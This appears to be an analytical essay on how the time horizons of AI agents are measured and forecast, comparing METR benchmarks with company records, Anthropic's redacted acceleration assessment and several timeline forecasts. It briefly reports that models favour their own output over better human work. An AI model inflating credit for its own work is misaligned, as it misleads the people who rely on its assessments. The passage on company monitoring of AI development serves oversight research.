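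Models and employees may both be unreliable judges of who led a project. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a model rating a project might similarly give AI too much credit. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an employee survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of problems with the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

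The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still evidence that AI's role grew quickly, if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. A constant bias in the ratings would have to be very large to produce a change of that size. But the rise is little evidence of how long the individual tasks were.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has made the most direct attempt to compare company records with benchmarks. His earlier *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) was skeptical of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In November he compared the companies' internal horizons with horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When he matched the models on both sides, the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's.

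Naam also calculated a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts them at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes obtained above from its two bands, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which also agrees with the table.

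The ratios depend heavily on Naam's choice of an 80% success rate. At 50% success, METR's measured horizon is 27 hours and OpenAI's is about 2.2 hours. That ratio of about 12 is still large, but much smaller than 133.

Naam responds to three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the index might not be the right measure. This objection is a strong one against the larger ratios. If the 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, like the figures it is compared with, it is far too long to be consistent with METR's own results. A 27-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 2.7 hours at 80% with a slope of 0.6, and 6.8 hours with a slope of 1. The conversion therefore seems to overstate the best models' horizon by a factor of four to ten. The objection is weaker against the matched comparison. If Naam used the same 12 minutes there, OpenAI's model had a converted horizon of 6.6 hours, which is at least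 within the range consistent with METR's result.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain why the ratios for the best models are about four times the matched ones, but not the matched ratios themselves, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own index scores. Anthropic's agents might do much better on Anthropic's work, but outsiders can't check because, as Naam notes, the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

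The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it first appears. Researchers sometimes ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to get a result from an idea that doesn't work. No agent can succeed at these, however capable it is, whereas METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite. If only a share a of the tasks is possible, the 80% horizon becomes

t = h(a/0.8 − 1)^(1/β)

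where h is the 50% horizon on the possible tasks. With a slope of 0.6, this is how much impossible tasks would shorten each horizon:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged |
| 10% | 31% shorter | 69% shorter |
| 15% | 45% shorter | 90% shorter |
| 18% | 52% shorter | 98% shorter |
| 20% | 57% shorter | none |

An 80% success rate allows only 20% of tasks to fail, whatever the cause. If just under 18% of delegated tasks were impossible, that alone would produce Naam's 33-fold ratio. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, and excluding uncertain outcomes may already remove some impossible tasks. But impossible tasks can't plausibly explain the gap at 50% success, because they would have to make up almost 40% of the total to shorten a 27-hour horizon to 2.2 hours.

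The objections therefore weaken Naam's ratios, but METR's results and OpenAI's still differ by a factor of about twelve at 50% success, and that gap needs explaining.

### What the gap consists of

Part of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. Naam argues that automatic scoring favors well-defined tasks over messy ones. AI training has a similar bias. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well for coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Agents should therefore be better at the kind of task in benchmarks than at much of what researchers need.

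Familiarity with the code may matter even more. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on METR's own repairs. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take, but that depends heavily on whether the person knows OpenAI's code. If its estimates are closer to an insider's time, a 2.2-hour horizon corresponds to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. METR's 27 hours is inside that range, so the difference in familiarity could account for the entire gap.

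The two also differ in scoring, since a researcher needs a usable result, not just one that passes tests. If researchers would accept 80% of the work that passes automatic checks, the earlier formula shortens a 27-hour horizon to 11.5 hours. Dividing by five to convert newcomers' hours into insiders' hours then gives 2.3 hours, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows that two modest and fairly plausible differences are enough to explain the gap.

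OpenAI's data therefore don't show that METR measured its tasks incorrectly, nor do METR's results show that OpenAI's agents are better than the company's records suggest. Naam is right, though, that researchers can't yet give an agent three days of ordinary work and expect a 50% chance that it will finish.

OpenAI could find out how much context matters without running new agents, by having its classifier estimate human times for METR tasks that people have already been timed on. If the classifier estimated one hour for tasks that took METR's baseliners five, researchers would know the conversion rate between the two scales. Private tasks would be best, since the classifier's training data might include the published times for public ones.

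### Finding month-long tasks in the records

OpenAI's November comparison covers tasks of up to eight hours, about a twentieth of a work-month. Longer tasks are harder to include because fewer people delegate them. In September, OpenAI left out any point on its graph of success rates that had fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. Under the same rule, the graph could include a point for month-long tasks only if at least 50 people each gave an agent a month of work.

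Researchers currently have little reason to give an agent a whole 167-hour project. The curve fitted to October's results, when extended to that length, gives a success rate of about 5%, or two or three successes in 50 attempts. The extrapolation is very rough, but a researcher who expected a success rate near that would divide the project and check each part.

If a person gave an agent a month of work in pieces, the records would show dozens of shorter tasks. Suppose a researcher completes a 167-hour project by giving an agent 40 tasks of about four hours each. The agent might succeed at all 40, but the researcher chose each one. Counting the project as one success would credit the agent with the researcher's planning, while counting 40 separate successes would ignore that together they produced a month of work.

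A company could instead record how many hours people put into each project. If the 167-hour project took 30 hours of human time, the agent saved 137 hours, or 82% of the labor. Tracking this percentage across projects of similar size would show progress long before agents could complete any of them alone. The percentage would also be closer than a time horizon to what an employer wants to know.

To measure a horizon, researchers would have to control which projects the agents got. They could choose 20 month-long projects at random from a company's plans, before anyone had judged whether an agent could do them, and give each to an agent with no further help. This would remove the selection problem, and researchers wouldn't need to invent tasks. People would still have to estimate the projects' lengths and judge the results, so the company would save only part of the cost of a benchmark. It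 would also have to accept delays when the agents failed.

### Access to the records

Outside researchers can do little of this without a company's cooperation. Anthropic gave the fullest access so far, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from mid-August to late October and took roughly 2.5 full-time employees. METR interviewed people at Anthropic about 15 times and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

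METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

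METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves. This is a serious limit because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

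METR had access to records of real work, but much of the evidence that the public can check still comes from benchmarks, mainly through the trend in AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

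Access also showed that a company's public account can differ from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the public wording sounded more definite than the evidence allowed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might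 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

People on both sides of this debate object to the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and regrets that Anthropic withheld evidence. Naam does not expect this, and calls the redactions irresponsible. Because the evidence is redacted, neither can use it to test the other's view.

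Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is reasonable for details of its research methods. It applies much less to counts of how many tasks of each length agents completed alone, completed with help or failed, and how many had an uncertain outcome. OpenAI has argued that AI companies, itself included, should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. If they all published these counts and an outside evaluator checked a random sample of the classifications, researchers could compare time horizons between companies without seeing the underlying work.

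## Forecasting beyond the longest measured task

Until companies publish such counts, anyone who wants to know when agents will manage month-long tasks has to extrapolate from shorter ones. There is a simple argument that this will go badly:

1. Forecasts of week- and month-long horizons need current measurements.
2. Direct measurement will lag behind the best agents.
3. The proxies that replace it are less well validated.
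4. Forecasts will therefore become less reliable just when they matter most.

One could reply that a forecast needs only an old measurement and a growth rate, and that researchers know the growth rate better than any single horizon. How much this helps depends on how far an error in either one would shift the forecast date.

### How errors move the date

For any doubling time D, in months, the earlier calculation of the time from a horizon of h to one of H becomes

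months = D × log₂(H/h)

If the true starting horizon is k times the measured horizon h, the forecast date for reaching a horizon H moves by D × log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. This shift is the same for every H. An error of d months in the doubling time moves the date by d × log₂(H/h), which grows as H increases.

If agents' time horizon starts at 27 hours, give or take a factor of two, and doubles every 3 to 5 months, it will reach one month, or 167 hours, in 5 to 18 months. Counting from 20 November 2026, that means between April 2027 and May 2028. In the fastest case, the horizon starts at 54 hours and needs 1.63 doublings of 3 months each. In the slowest, it starts at 13.5 hours and needs 3.63 doublings of 5 months each.

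The next table fixes the start at exactly 27 hours, to show the effect of the doubling time alone:

| Target horizon | Doubling time of 3 months | Doubling time of 5 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 1.7 months | 2.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 7.9 months | 13.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 2,004 hours (12 work-months) | 18.6 months | 31.1 months | 12.4 months |

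If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an uncertainty of a factor of two either way in the starting horizon spreads the forecast dates in every row over 7.2 months. For a month-long horizon, this affects the forecast date more than uncertainty about the doubling time does. The effect of uncertainty about the doubling time grows with the length of the horizon being forecast, and becomes the larger of the two only beyond about two work-months.

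Even a very large disagreement about the length of time horizons has a limited effect on forecast dates. Naam found a 33-fold gap between index-based horizons and OpenAI's internal ones, which is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. At the older pace of 207 days per doubling, the gap would be 34 months.

Measurements also become outdated. If METR couldn't measure the best agents again until November 2027, forecasters would have to extrapolate a year ahead from the 27-hour figure. With the same uncertainties as before, their estimate of the horizon would range from 71 hours (under two work weeks) to 864 hours (over five work-months).

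### How steady is the pace?

ErnestScribbler found that reworking the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that small would move the date when agents reach a month-long horizon by less than a month. But this is evidence about past growth in horizons, on tasks that already existed.

Forecasts can change substantially with the assumed pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. He assumed that their time horizons would double every 170 days, which means about 8.6 doublings in that time. Greenblatt gave the doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, 8.6 doublings would take between 3.2 and 4.9 years.

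The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 would have given 2.6 years, which is outside that range. But that doubling time is for 50% horizons, and the 80% trend may differ. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, wrote that growth in 80% horizons seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower rate after o3. Greenblatt had little confidence in a four-year extrapolation anyway, because growth in computing might slow and growth in horizons might speed up.

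The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, and METR described the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contains. Even if agents improved steadily, the doubling time might not stay constant, because Fithian found that doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty.

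There are also reasons to expect the pace to change. According to the post on METR's January figures, the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. That spending can't keep growing faster than total spending on computing once it is a large share of the total, so the post's forecast was that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no sign of this yet, but the reasoning still seems sound. If the slowdown began now, a month-long horizon would take about twice as long to arrive as it would at the 3.5-month pace.

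Forecasters would need new measurements to notice a slowdown. Six months after a 27-hour measurement, the best horizon would be 86 hours at the recent pace and 49 hours at the slower one. METR would need many tasks longer than a work week to distinguish the two. The pace of growth is better known than the horizon itself, but this will remain true only if someone keeps measuring the horizon.

### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

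METR's measurements fell behind in 2026 but later partly caught up. In May, METR warned about horizons above 16 hours, and in November it published its results on TH2. In the six months between, forecasters had no reliable horizon for the best agents.

In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

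Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's existing suite. To get there from 12 hours in ten months, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months or less.

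The January forecast has so far held up better. METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models is close to the forecast's median and well inside its range. That figure doesn't refute the March guess, because METR measured it on new and harder tasks, and Cotra was guessing about tasks like the old ones. Unless METR builds more tasks like the old ones, her guess may never be tested.

The results from the two suites are also inconsistent. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in the autumn is only 1.2 doublings, far fewer than a 3.6-month doubling time implies. At that pace, a horizon of 27 hours in the autumn implies one of about 5 to 7 hours in February, depending on when the best model came out. METR's correction for noise had put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, so the older suite may have overestimated its horizon. Harder tasks in TH2 would also produce this mismatch. A forecaster who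 drew one line through both results would get the pace badly wrong, which is a good reason to rerun older models on every new suite.

Cotra revised the forecast partly because agents had written a browser and a compiler. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified jobs, so those projects were weaker evidence about the less precisely specified tasks in the forecast.

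### What forecasters used instead

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the inputs to its forecasts during the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They were forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

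To estimate the date of this milestone from time horizons, the forecasters had to decide how long a horizon it requires. Kokotajlo lowered that requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. With his four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by more than six months, and no measurement could show which requirement was right.

By August the group considered this a huge weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They kept horizons as one input and added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

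Uplift became their favorite. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which give an arrival after 21 months, in May 2028.

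The target matters less in this model. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median from the group's full model, adds only 3.5 months. The starting point matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well:

| Present uplift | Basis | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's trial results | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

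The range is 31 months wide. Both ends are probably wrong in known directions, since METR thought its trial understated the benefit and employees probably overstate it. Even so, forecasters have replaced a quantity that researchers can measure to within a factor of a few with one that depends largely on judgment. Lifland and colleagues defend the survey's trend by arguing that a constant bias would not change the doubling time, the same argument people make for horizons. It is less convincing for a survey, because employees' enthusiasm could easily grow as they use AI more.

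All three inputs gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had estimated each input. The same forecasters chose the parameters for all three, though they tried to do so before looking at the results.

In November the group moved its dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concentrated on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

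| Input | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's report on Anthropic | February 2027 |

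None of the first four extends a measured time horizon. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasts most. It estimated that the pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translated those estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

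They were right to make a large change after such a surprise, but the input is uncertain. The figure of 1.7 matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. Raising 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's range, to the same power gives 1.2 and 2.4. One version of their calculation assumed a speed-up of 1.2 for May, so they would have learned little new if the low end were correct.

Converting one proxy into another can enlarge the errors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the same doubling of progress and estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress also depends on computing power, which hasn't sped up in the same way, so Cotra estimated that algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, and researchers would have to work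 4 to 9 times as fast. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that they must be working about 10 times as fast.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a figure of about 12. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but squaring a range of 2 to 3 gives a range of 4 to 9, which increases the uncertainty from 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold. Cotra also says that a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

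### Acting before the measurements arrive

Forecasts of when agents will reach a month-long horizon now span fewer months, but the span is wider relative to the time remaining. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that agents would get there between mid-2028 and mid-2031, a range of three years. The range worked out above is only 13 months wide, because agents are much closer to the target. However, it runs from 5 to 18 months away, so the latest date is nearly four times as distant as the earliest, compared with about twice as distant in the 2025 forecast. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it matters for planning. A government that needed nine months to prepare could be fairly confident in 2025 that it had them, but now it can't tell whether it does.

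One response is to act on forecasts instead of waiting for results. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it by observing or expecting a year of progress that would normally take two, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the research.

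Observation alone would be too slow, according to the filing, because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend changes, the research behind the change is already done. Anthropic also admitted that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 13 months after the faster period began, long enough for time horizons to grow twelvefold at the recent pace.

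A company also loses little by acting early if the response would be useful anyway. Anthropic's plans at the threshold include recording critical AI development work, searching those records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. These measures would be useful even if the expected acceleration never came. A company would lose far more by pausing development, so it would reasonably want better evidence first.

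Outsiders can't test Anthropic's statement. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models or the size or date of the expected acceleration, and that forecasts for future models were among the material METR couldn't share. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast now and let METR publish it a year later, when it would be of little use to competitors. Readers would then learn how far to trust the company's next forecast.

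Companies could also set limits directly on a proxy, without converting it into hours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Companies can measure loss without building long tasks, so such a limit would avoid most of the delay. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within its loss limit while more reinforcement learning took its agents from week-long tasks to month-long ones.
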